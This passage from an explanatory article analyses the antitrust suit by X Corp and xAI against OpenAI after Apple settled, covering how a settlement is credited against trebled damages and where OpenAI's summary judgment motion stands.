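Each defendant can be liable for the whole loss, so the settlement does not cut OpenAI's exposure in half. OpenAI also cannot make Apple pay a share later. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a case about fixing the price of concrete, the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law gives a defendant no right to make its alleged partners contribute to damages.

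OpenAI would get credit for whatever Apple paid for the same harm, since a plaintiff should not collect twice for one loss. Courts generally triple the damages before subtracting the settlement, as the federal appeals court in San Francisco did in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957). This order makes a large difference, as the table shows using a hypothetical verdict that the conduct had cost the plaintiffs $1 billion.

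| Apple's payment | OpenAI owes if the court subtracts after tripling | OpenAI would owe if the court subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 million | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $500 million | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |

Subtracting the settlement before trebling would reduce the plaintiffs' damages by three dollars for every dollar they accepted from Apple, giving them much less reason to settle. Under the usual method, they lose nothing overall by settling if they win at trial, because Apple's and OpenAI's payments add up to $3 billion in every row.

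In practice, the calculation would be more complicated, because Apple's payment, if there was one, may have covered the smartphone claims as well, and OpenAI would get credit only for the part that compensated the same losses. The court would have to look at the settlement again to work out that part. OpenAI would then have a much better argument for seeing at least the amount, and Pittman's September ruling should not prevent it from asking.

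All this assumes that the plaintiffs can prove substantial damages, which would be hard if the integration was as little used as OpenAI says.

### Where the case against OpenAI stands

By the time Pittman ruled on the settlement, discovery had closed and he had given OpenAI extra time to prepare a motion for summary judgment, according to MacDailyNews. The extra time explains how OpenAI could still seek a ruling so close to the original trial date of 19 October. The court and the parties had also discussed a trial in January 2027, MacDailyNews reported. If the trial began on the first Monday of that month, the court's usual deadline for summary judgment motions, 90 days before trial, would be about 6 October 2026.

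OpenAI's arguments became public on 23 September. The most important part may be its account that it asked Apple for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused. If the negotiating documents confirm this, claims 1 and 7 lose much of their basis. Claims 4 and 5 do not require an agreement, but the plaintiffs' main example of conduct that excluded rivals was Apple's deal with OpenAI.

The request for exclusivity could also hurt OpenAI, because a jury might see it as evidence of the specific intent that claim 5 requires. But companies often have legitimate reasons to ask for exclusivity, and an intention that Apple blocked would not prove that anyone was excluded.

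OpenAI has described the lawsuit as part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. He and xAI had already lost two other cases against OpenAI in 2026, neither of which decided anything about its deal with Apple. In May, a jury found that Musk had sued too late over OpenAI's turn towards profit, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In June, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit without permission to amend it, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025).

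If Pittman grants summary judgment on all eight remaining claims, X Corp and xAI can appeal to the federal appeals court in New Orleans. A successful appeal would revive the claims against OpenAI but not those against Apple, because the plaintiffs gave those up themselves.
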